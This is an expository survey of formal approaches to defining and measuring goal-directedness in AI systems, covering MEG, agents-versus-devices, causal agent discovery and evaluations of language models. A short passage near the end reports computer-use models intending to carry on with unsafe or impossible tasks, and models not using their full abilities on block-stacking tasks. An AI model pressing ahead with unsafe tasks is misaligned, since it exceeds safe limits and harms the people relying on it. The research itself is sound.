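People often agree in their judgements of what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. Researchers often assume "noisy rationality", under which an agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. This assumption excludes the anti-rational walker. However, if a walker with a faulty map kept entering the same dead end, researchers using the assumption would probably infer that the walker liked dead ends.

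### What more observation can reveal

Suppose an observer does know what a person would do for each candidate goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, divide the uncertainty that remains after watching one stretch of behaviour into two parts:

H(goal | trajectory) = H(goal | policy) + H(policy | trajectory)

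The trajectory is the sequence of states the observer sees. Goals count as having the same policy if they lead to the same choices in every situation reachable from the starting point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the first term on the right goal-policy aliasing, which arises when several goals produce the same policy. They call the other term policy-trajectory ambiguity, which arises when different policies produce the same trajectory.

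A simple example is a walker in a long corridor with an exit at the right end and a battery charger at the left end. The floor is slippery, so one move in ten goes the wrong way. The walker's goal is equally likely to be the exit, the right end, the charger or the left end, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal. These four goals produce only two policies, "go right" and "go left".

| Moves observed | Aliasing | Ambiguity | Total uncertainty |
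|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 1.47 bits |
| 3 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 1.14 bits |

Watching for longer could bring the ambiguity close to 0, but the aliasing would remain at 1 bit. With a hundred equally likely goals and still only two policies, the observer would start with 6.64 bits of uncertainty about the goal and could never remove more than 1 bit.

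Moving the charger to the middle of the corridor would make the goals "the charger" and "the left-hand end" produce different policies, which would reduce aliasing. Changing the conditions can therefore reduce both aliasing and ambiguity, whereas more observation under the same conditions reduces only ambiguity.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations, each with five possible goals and eight possible actions. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty, an average of 1.69 remained as ambiguity and only 0.14 as aliasing. Each goal was a single outcome and the person made only one move, so two goals had little opportunity to coincide, and the low figure does not show that aliasing is usually minor. Aliasing would have been higher if the candidates had included shaped versions of each goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their figures depend on which goals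 are listed and how likely each one is at the start.

Behaviour can also reveal a goal without achieving it. In one example, a person has two possible goals and reaches the chosen one 90% of the time, which gives an observer 0.9 bits of information. If someone crosses the controls, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, the person never succeeds, but the observer still gets 0.9 bits. An observer who did not know about the crossing would mistake each goal for the other, much like someone who took an anti-rational walker for a rational one.

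### Interpreting systems as if they had goals

Some researchers accept that many goals may fit the same system and try to define exactly when a goal fits. They ask when a system behaves as if it were a rational agent, and leave open whether it is one.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) applies this idea to a machine's internal states. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a task in which the true state of the world is hidden. Sensor readings give clues to this state, actions can change it, and each action earns a reward. The standard solution is to keep a belief state (a probability for every hidden state), update it by Bayes' rule after each reading, and take the action with the highest expected total reward.

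An interpretation consists of a POMDP and a map that assigns a belief state to each of the machine's internal states. It fits if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
- In every state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and its interpretation together an agent. Unlike Dennett, they don't require the interpretation to improve anyone's predictions.

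Suppose a robot faces two doors, with a prize behind one of them, and a lamp points to one door at every step. The robot waits in its starting state until the lamp's first signal moves it to state L or state R. It then stays in that state and opens the left door (in L) or the right door (in R) at every step. We can assign a 50–50 belief to the starting state and certainty to L and R. If opening the correct door is worth 1 each time, opening the wrong one −2 and waiting 0, every action is the best one for the robot's belief. This interpretation fits as long as we model the lamp as never wrong.

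The interpretation no longer fits if the imagined lamp is wrong one time in ten. State L would have to mean 90% confidence after one "left" signal and 98.8% after two, and one state cannot represent both beliefs. The requirement to fit therefore rules out some interpretations. But Biehl and Virgo only require the beliefs to be consistent with the imagined lamp, so the beliefs can be wrong about the actual lamp, which could be broken.

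The input-ignoring counter also has an interpretation that fits. We can read each of its states as certainty about the position of a hidden clock, which has four positions and advances one per step. If the reward is for displaying the clock's position, the counter always takes the best action under this interpretation, even if no such clock exists.

McGregor and colleagues consider only a system's behaviour, which they represent as a transducer. The transducer gives the probabilities of the system's next output and specifies which transducer describes the system after each output and input. It resembles an epsilon-transducer but does not assume that the process has been running for ever.

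The imagined world is also a transducer, called a teleo-environment. It receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also emits a signal, either "success" or "nothing", that the system cannot see. The goal is to make success happen at least once. If no other policy has a higher probability of doing so than the system's, the teleo-environment is a permissible description of the system's beliefs and goal. It combines the two, so changing the goal means changing the imagined world.

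McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, its continuation after any possible step is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update uses the system's action and sensor reading, as Bayes' rule would, but also assumes that success has not yet happened. They call this update value-laden filtering.

In a simple everyday counterpart to their example, a stranded hiker sends a distress call on a radio that has a 90% chance of working and gives no sign either way. If the radio works, rescuers are coming, and a second call would only bring more of them. If it is broken, only a fire will attract help. A second call leaves the chance of rescue at 90%, while a fire raises it to 100%. The hiker should therefore light the fire, just as if the radio were certainly broken.

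Value-laden filtering attributes that certainty to the hiker. But McGregor and colleagues also show how to build a second interpretation, in which success can happen only once and beliefs follow the ordinary Bayes' rule. The hiker is then 90% confident that the radio works and places no value on a second rescue. Both interpretations are consistent with lighting the fire, so we can't infer from that action what the hiker believes about the radio.

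*Formalising the intentional stance 2* defines a "doom" environment in which success never comes. Every policy is optimal there, as with the zero reward. Requiring a system's policy to be the only optimal one would exclude such cases, but it would not rule out any deterministic policy, meaning one that involves no chance. McGregor and colleagues prove that every such policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment. They imagine an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. The counter's policy would be the only optimal one if the counter "believed" that showing 3 after 1 would do this. The paper calls the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for the idea that the behaviour of agents has special features.

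### Choosing among the interpretations that fit

Anyone with complete descriptions of a system and an interpretation can check whether the two fit, and all correct checks will give the same answer. The as-if approach therefore makes precise one part of Dennett's claim that the success of the intentional stance is objective. But it does not identify a system's goal, and if one fitting interpretation were enough for agency, even the counter would be an agent. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework cannot yet identify the more natural or useful interpretations. Other researchers score interpretations by how well they predict behaviour. Another option is to try to filter out bad interpretations, but every filter relies on an assumption.

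Requiring the observed policy to be the only best one excludes the zero reward and the doom environment, but it also excludes some sensible interpretations. For example, if a maze has two equally short routes to the exit, the planner's policy is not the only best one for reaching the exit, so the requirement excludes reaching the exit as its goal. The requirement also does not exclude the imagined world in which any departure from the policy is fatal.

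One response is to allow only goals about where the walker ends up, not which moves it makes. This excludes "wants to move right" and the shaped reward in the corridor, where arriving in square 1 earns 0 or −10 depending on where the walker came from. However, it could also exclude goals that a delivery robot might really have, such as saving its battery or staying off the grass on the way.

Simplicity may be more useful than Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests, at least for prediction. In a maze of 100 squares, listing a move for every square except the exit takes at most 198 bits, which is probably fewer than a program that searches for exits would need. For a thousand such mazes, the lists take up to 198,000 bits, but the search program stays the same length if it receives each map as input. Simplicity should therefore begin to favour the explanation "it looks for the exit" once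 a walker has found its way out of enough mazes. Simplicity still won't determine whether looking for the exit should be attributed to the reward or the planner, but an engineer can predict the walker's next move without knowing that.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer may involve the limits on what a system can remember or compute. For example, suppose a driver needs to turn at the second of two identical junctions but cannot remember whether one has already gone by. Always turning and never turning both fail. Turning with probability p at each junction succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest, at 25%, when p is one half. For a driver with no memory, tossing a coin at each junction is therefore the only optimal policy, although it looks aimless. Knowing a system's limits can thus reveal a goal that is not apparent from its behaviour. But an observer can choose the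 limits to suit the conclusion. In the extreme case, if we say that a system could not have had any other policy, its policy is optimal for every goal.

Experiments that change the surroundings rely less on the observer's judgement. Barring the exit in the corridor would show whether the walker likes the middle square, because a walker that liked it would keep returning and one that disliked it would stay in square 1. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh shows that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics would remove this kind of ambiguity, leaving only harmless differences in the reward's scale. Observers would still be unable to rule out shaped rewards if the reward could depend on both the state before a move and the state after it.

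But such experiments assume that the system acts rationally and keeps the same goal when its surroundings change. These are strong assumptions for a trained network, which may perform badly in mazes unlike those it was trained on. If it stops beside an unfamiliar wall, it may have reached its goal, or it may be unable to find a way round.

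## Numerical measures of goal-directedness

Even when many goals fit a system, some predict its behaviour better than others, and some systems are easier to predict without mentioning goals. Several researchers have turned these comparisons into scores, most of which compare a prediction based on a goal with an alternative, such as a mechanical rule or a random choice. These scores therefore depend on which goals and alternatives the researcher allows.

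### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "turn left at a wall". An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable each kind of description makes the observed behaviour, averaging over many descriptions of that kind. They treat the two kinds as equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

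P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test case was a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the only candidate goals. A device could respond only to its own last move and the contents of the cell ahead, but this still allowed more than 10¹⁴ different rules.

| Path | Verdict | Odds |
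|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach and the path was long. Neither the agent nor the device description predicted the random moves well, but the method has only these two options, so it classified the moves as a device's by default.

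On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents never change goals, the device description fits this path much better than the agent description. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description fit the same path much better. The verdict therefore depended on what the observer assumed about agents.

Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also show how hard it is to find a neutral prior. One candidate gives higher probability to descriptions that are shorter as computer programs. But a device program can contain a planner and a goal, so an agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of the planner. Penalising slow programs as well removes this limit, but the penalty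 then counts planning time for devices and not for agents, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for a goal's length.

The lookup table and the planner get the same result, since the method uses only behaviour. Suppose either one moves a walker along a 20-step route with a single best move at each square, and the device model has to learn the move for each square separately. It gives each move a probability of 1/4 on the first visit, so it needs 2 bits per move, or 40 bits in total. An agent model with four candidate goals needs only about 6.4 bits, so the method strongly favours "agent", even for the table. Orseau and colleagues accept verdicts like this. They note that the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead, and that "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than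 a list of its weights. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally short, so its behaviour is only weak evidence for either.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use random choice, rather than a set of devices, as the alternative to a goal. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better one can predict what a system does by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

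A goal alone does not predict behaviour, because a clumsy system and a skilful one may share it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take each level of success that a system could achieve and use the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing except the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, this policy chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β represents how rational the system is. When β is 0 the policy chooses at random, at large positive values it nearly always takes the best option, and at large negative values it nearly always takes the worst.

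If π_β is this policy and n is the number of options at each decision, the score for most tasks of this kind is

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log₂ π_β(decision) − log₂(1/n)]

The sum covers all the decisions in a run, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time, the best prediction based on this goal has a β of about 0.69, which gives the mouse an 80% probability of getting the cheese. The average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or −0.72. A random guess scores log₂ ½, or −1, so assuming the goal improves the prediction by 0.28 bits, which is the mouse's score. A mouse that always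 gets the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that gets it half the time scores 0.

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so it also scores 0 for this goal. Regular behaviour is therefore not enough for a positive MEG score. However, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, the same as one that gets it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues say the equal scores fit the idea of measuring how unlikely a result is to be accidental, and they suggest adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance. The sign would not help with the anti-rational walker, which behaves exactly like a walker that wants the exit.

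Multiplying every utility by the same number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves MEG unchanged. Multiplying them does change the result of a simpler method that fixes β at 1. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the simpler method predicts the correct move with a probability of 88%. If we double the utilities, this probability rises to 98%, so the mouse seems more goal-directed even though its behavior is the same. Under MEG, the best β halves when the utilities double, so the prediction doesn't change.

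In tasks with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues find β by trial and error. They start with some value, work out the policy it implies by reasoning backwards from the last step, and compare that policy's expected utility with the real system's. They raise β if the real system does better and lower it if it does worse. This reliably approaches the best value because prediction quality has only one peak as β varies. The highest possible score is the sum of log₂ n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, so a maze-solver that makes ten four-way choices can score up to 20 bits.

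### Which goals to allow

When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. The class might be all the functions that a particular neural network can represent. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm then adjusts the network's weights and β together to improve the prediction. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, so in general it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

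Researchers tested one measure of goal-directedness in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A walker starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes blows it upwards. The researchers extended the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the goal-directedness of the best policy for each version in nats.

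| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the learned utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy steers toward the goal. The learned utility kept a high score because the walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted this better. An engineer who relied on these scores would conclude that the walker's goal was narrower than the reward that shaped its policy. In the first row, the true reward scored higher than the learned utility, so the search probably missed the best utility.

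The score can also depend on what kind of mistakes a system makes. A policy that departed from the best move 10% of the time scored 2.4 nats for the true reward and 26.1 for the learned utility. This is probably because serious mistakes are rare under π_β, whereas when this policy erred, it was as likely to step towards the cliff as anywhere else.

If the class of utilities is too rich, the score becomes meaningless. When utilities can depend on the moves themselves, the mouse that always goes left scores a full bit for the goal of going left. The input-ignoring counter scores 2 bits per step, the maximum for four options, for the goal of showing the number after the last one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions if the class is rich enough. McGregor and colleagues have a similar result, that every such policy is the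 only optimal one for some imagined world. MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. They propose allowing only utilities over variables outside the system, such as the walker's position, but someone has to choose those variables. If a system steers something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

The score also depends on which options the researcher lists. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit if its options are left and right. If the researcher adds "stay still" and "turn back", which the mouse never does, random guessing becomes less accurate and the score rises to 2 bits.

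MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions can affect an outcome only through some earlier event, the system's score for that event is at least as high as its score for the outcome, provided we allow every utility function over each. For example, if the only way to the exit is through a door, the system scores at least as high for the door as for the exit. Researchers therefore do not have to look far into the future for evidence of steering, but they also cannot tell from a high score whether reaching the door is the system's final goal or a means to something else.

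### Sampling rewards and measuring distances

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that the policy would arise from a randomly drawn goal, divided by the probability of drawing that policy at random. This measure doesn't require a search for the single best goal. In one version the random goals are sparse, meaning that they reward only a few states, because a system needs to look ahead to reach a distant reward.

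In the three-square corridor, each of the four deterministic policies has a probability of 1/4 if we draw policies at random. Suppose we instead choose one square at random and reward the walker only for arriving there. It is best to go right from both squares if the reward is at the exit, left from both if it is at square 1, and back and forth if it is in the middle. Each of these three policies has a probability of 1/3, and so a score of (1/3)/(1/4) = 4/3. The remaining policy, which goes left from square 1 and right from square 2, scores 0. If the reward can also be a penalty, however, this policy is one of the best ways to avoid a penalty in the middle, and its score rises to 1/3. The score therefore depends on which goals can be drawn and how likely each one is.

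Calculating these probabilities is impractical for large systems, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate them. They generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states and four actions each. In half, they calculated the best policy for a random reward, and in the other half they used a random policy. Random policies stayed in the same state more often, which was the most useful clue for telling the two apart.

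They then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, training some versions on one random token in each text and others on every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could also tell the two kinds apart on a different set of mathematics problems, and it ranked models trained on ten tokens between them. The training method therefore leaves a detectable trace. But learning from one token instead of every token is only loosely analogous to pursuing a distant reward, and the experiment does not show that the models trained on one token had more of a goal.

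In March 2026, Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposed measuring how far a system's reward is from the reward of an ideal agent. The comparison first puts both rewards into a standard form, s:

distance from ideal agency = m(s(system's reward), s(ideal reward))

Here m is an ordinary distance between lists of numbers. The standard form removes differences that do not affect which policy is best, including those in scale and potential shaping. The corridor's shaped reward would therefore have distance 0 from the plain reward for reaching the exit.

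But the proposal must start from the system's reward, which cannot be determined from its behaviour. It also needs an ideal. Kapelko's combines curiosity, which rewards an agent for finding things it cannot yet predict, with empowerment, which rewards it for having many options with reliable results. A planner whose only goal is to reach the exit might be far from this ideal, because reaching the exit ends its run and leaves it with no options. Kapelko concedes that the definition of agency behind the ideal "rests on rather weak formal grounds", and reports no experiments with the metric.

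### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Much of their argument consists of variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example.

In the simplest variation there is no cheese, so no policy does better than moving at random. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 in such cases, where a system's decisions cannot affect the utility. Every policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is random choice, which predicts the system's decisions no better than a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence, which may be true of the definition in words but not of the formula. MacDermott and colleagues' proof also covers another of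 Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a stone that craves cheese but cannot move.

They reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available without cheese, so all behaviours are equally directed towards it. That is correct, but the degree is 0 bits for all of them. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse that loves cheese and one that is indifferent to it both score 0 in an empty grid, so an experimenter can only tell them apart in a grid that contains cheese.

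Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. They say that whether MacDermott and colleagues' proposition covers this case depends on what it means to affect the utility. As stated, the proposition applies only if the causal model has no path from the mouse's move to the outcome, and a modeler might include one. But the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility, which is true here, so MEG is 0 with or without that path. Rajcic and Søgaard's worry applies if the utility also depends on something the mouse can change, such as how long it takes to reach the hole.

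None of the propositions answers their objection about granularity. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now or relief from hunger. Suppose the only cheese is cheddar and the mouse always goes to it. "Cheese" and "cheddar" then both score 1 bit. If the experimenter uses brie in half the trials, the scores separate:

| Mouse | Score for "cheese" | Score for "cheddar" |
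|---|---|---|
| Goes to either kind | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Goes to cheddar, but moves at random when there is brie | 0.19 bits | 0.5 bits |

MEG can therefore compare a broad goal with a narrow one, but only if someone thinks of the distinction and builds a test for it. Some finer distinction will always remain untested, such as one between two brands of cheddar.

In their last variation, two mice look for the same cheese and each watches what the other does. A causal model of this can contain a loop, with each mouse's decision affecting the other's, and the usual calculations do not allow loops. If the mice are competing, one might move away from the cheese as a bluff, so the other has to reason about its rival's reasoning. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the methods for handling such cases quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. MacDermott and colleagues'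 propositions do not address this. Modelling separate time steps is a partial solution, as it removes the loop when each mouse sees only the other's previous move. An experimenter could score one mouse while treating the other's policy as part of the surroundings, but the score might change as soon as the other mouse learned a new strategy.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. They do not consider such measures fundamentally misguided, but ask researchers to state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues say something similar about their own choice of variables. On this view, the score depends on a frame (the variables, options and class of goals) but is not subjective. The result about the door and the exit supplies a small part of the conversion law that Abel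 and colleagues lack, by showing how scores in two different frames must be related.

### Whether language models use the abilities they have

MEG does not separate motivation from ability. If a mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, it may be trying hard with a poor sense of smell, or it may have an excellent sense of smell and not always bother. Its score is 0.28 bits in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

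goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

If 80% is the best the mouse can do, its score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5), or 1. If it can get the cheese every time, its score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested models on a simulated table with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm (2 and 4 inches) tall. There were four main tasks:

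- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights the model can find out only by taking noisy measurements.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: build those two towers, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
- Combined: build the two towers without being told the heights.

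They also tested each ability separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate the height of one block. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task to predict how well the model would do if it performed every part of the task as well as it had in isolation. With five blocks, two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of the predicted 2 cm improvement over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

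The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and their scores on the two tasks that required measuring were too close to 1 to tell whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any more.

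Greater ability did not always mean a higher score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed. Longer conversations were not the main reason for such shortfalls, since Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

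The method assumes that a model tries its best on the separate tests. If the model made little effort on those too, the method would underestimate its ability and therefore overestimate its goal-directedness. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model might therefore score low because it has another goal.

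Developers have since released much stronger models. Studies of some newer ones have measured related properties, but not the same score:

- Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15. It chose fewer optimal moves in larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a key was necessary to open a door, the model always fetched it. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs.
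- *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested models that operate computers, including GPT-5, on tasks where carrying on would be unsafe, unreliable or impossible. On average, the models showed an intention to carry on in 80.8% of cases.
- *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not. As models become more capable, the share of error due to variance changes in a way that depends on the difficulty of the task.

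The useless key distracted the model from its assigned goal, and the computer-use models often pursued their goals when they should have stopped. These results make it doubtful that newer models simply need more motivation. A single score for effort would not distinguish the two problems.

Dividing a system's error into bias and variance could help to distinguish a wrong goal from erratic behavior. Suppose two thermostats are meant to keep a room at 20 °C (68 °F). The first always keeps it at 22 °C, while the second keeps it at 18 °C half the time and 22 °C the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the error is all bias for the first and all variance for the second. The first behaves as if its target were 22 °C. However, a thermostat with the correct target and a sensor that reads 2 °C too low would behave the same way, so a consistent error does not prove that the goal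 is wrong.

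## Testing whether a system adapts

Researchers can change what a system's actions achieve and see whether its policy changes in response, rather than scoring how well a goal predicts what it does. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug that a plumber chose. If the pipe were wider, the plumber would choose a bigger plug, but the rock would stay the same. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this difference to define an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices could mistake the rock for an agent because it considers only what a system actually does.

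### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

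Three ordinary variables describe a single trial: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side. Pushing the mouse to the left in one trial changes its position but no mechanism. Putting the cheese on the left in 90% of all trials changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about it. If the mouse then starts going left, the mechanism for getting the cheese has affected the mechanism for the choice.

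Causal models usually assume that this doesn't happen. The way altitude affects air temperature, for instance, does not depend on what the temperature goes on to affect. Kenton and colleagues look for agents where the assumption fails. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the causal arrows. Hold all variables but two fixed, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese.
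2. Separate ends from means. If experimenters hand out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to disconnect, and the response to the cheese remains.
3. Check that the system adapts because of what its choice achieves. If experimenters put the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses, it no longer has a reason to respond to the cheese's location.
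4. Label the variables. An arrow between mechanisms is "terminal" if it survives the second step and disappears in the third. The variable whose mechanism it comes from is a utility, and the one whose mechanism it leads to is a decision. Variables linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

MacDermott and colleagues' score leaves open whether a walker that heads for a door is after the door or the exit behind it. In the second step, experimenters could test this by bricking up the far side of the door. A walker that was after the exit would stop going to the door once it learned about the bricks.

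Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives correct labels under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best available choice after every intervention. Another fails if a person and a robot share a goal, and the algorithm then assigns all their decisions to a single agent. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* adds that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

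The experiments would also be laborious. To rule out an arrow between two of 20 yes-or-no variables, someone following the algorithm exactly would have to try all 262,144 settings of the other 18. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, commented on the forum version that the paper is mainly valuable because the experiment could be run in principle, which helps make informal arguments precise.

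### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues concede that the labels depend on which variables a modeller includes. They give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
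| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a decision in one model, a utility in another and neither in the third. Leaving out a decision moves its label to its effects, and leaving out a utility moves its label to its causes. Someone with the full model can use these rules to work out which labels the other two modellers will find. This is a limited version of the conversion law missing from the argument that agency depends on a frame.

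The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Some reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. If the model includes both, the algorithm finds two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. A coarser model without the critic contains one agent, whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. In *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), the forum post that announced the paper, Kenton expects using a coarser model to affect the number of agents but not whether there are any, and acknowledges having no results on this.

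In the comments on that post, Ryan Carey objected that a physical system does not come divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but replied that a repeated game provides a natural one. If someone repeatedly chooses between slot machines, the decision rule is whatever stays fixed during a round and can change between rounds. This answer works well for a mouse that goes through many separate trials, but less well for a system that can change its approach halfway through a task. Another commenter pointed out that people often switch policies in response to a single event.

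### Changing the rule

A simpler test comes from Kagan and colleagues' three classes of system, which they define with equations. I is the input, R is the output and ε is random noise:

- Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)
- Class III: R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t), where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t))

An amplifier can illustrate all three classes. In Class I, the output is the input multiplied by a gain, α, which may change over time but not because of the input, as when someone turns the volume knob. In Class II, a fixed transformation, T, can reshape the input and draw on memory, as when an amplifier adds an echo. In Class III, the transformation changes after each output according to a rule, G, as when an amplifier turns itself down after playing something loud.

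Kagan and colleagues consider being in Class III necessary for agency but not sufficient. An ink-jet printer shows why. It prints more faintly as it uses up its ink, so its past output changes how it turns files into pages, which satisfies the Class III equations. But it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, because its printing would fade in the same way whatever the pages were for.

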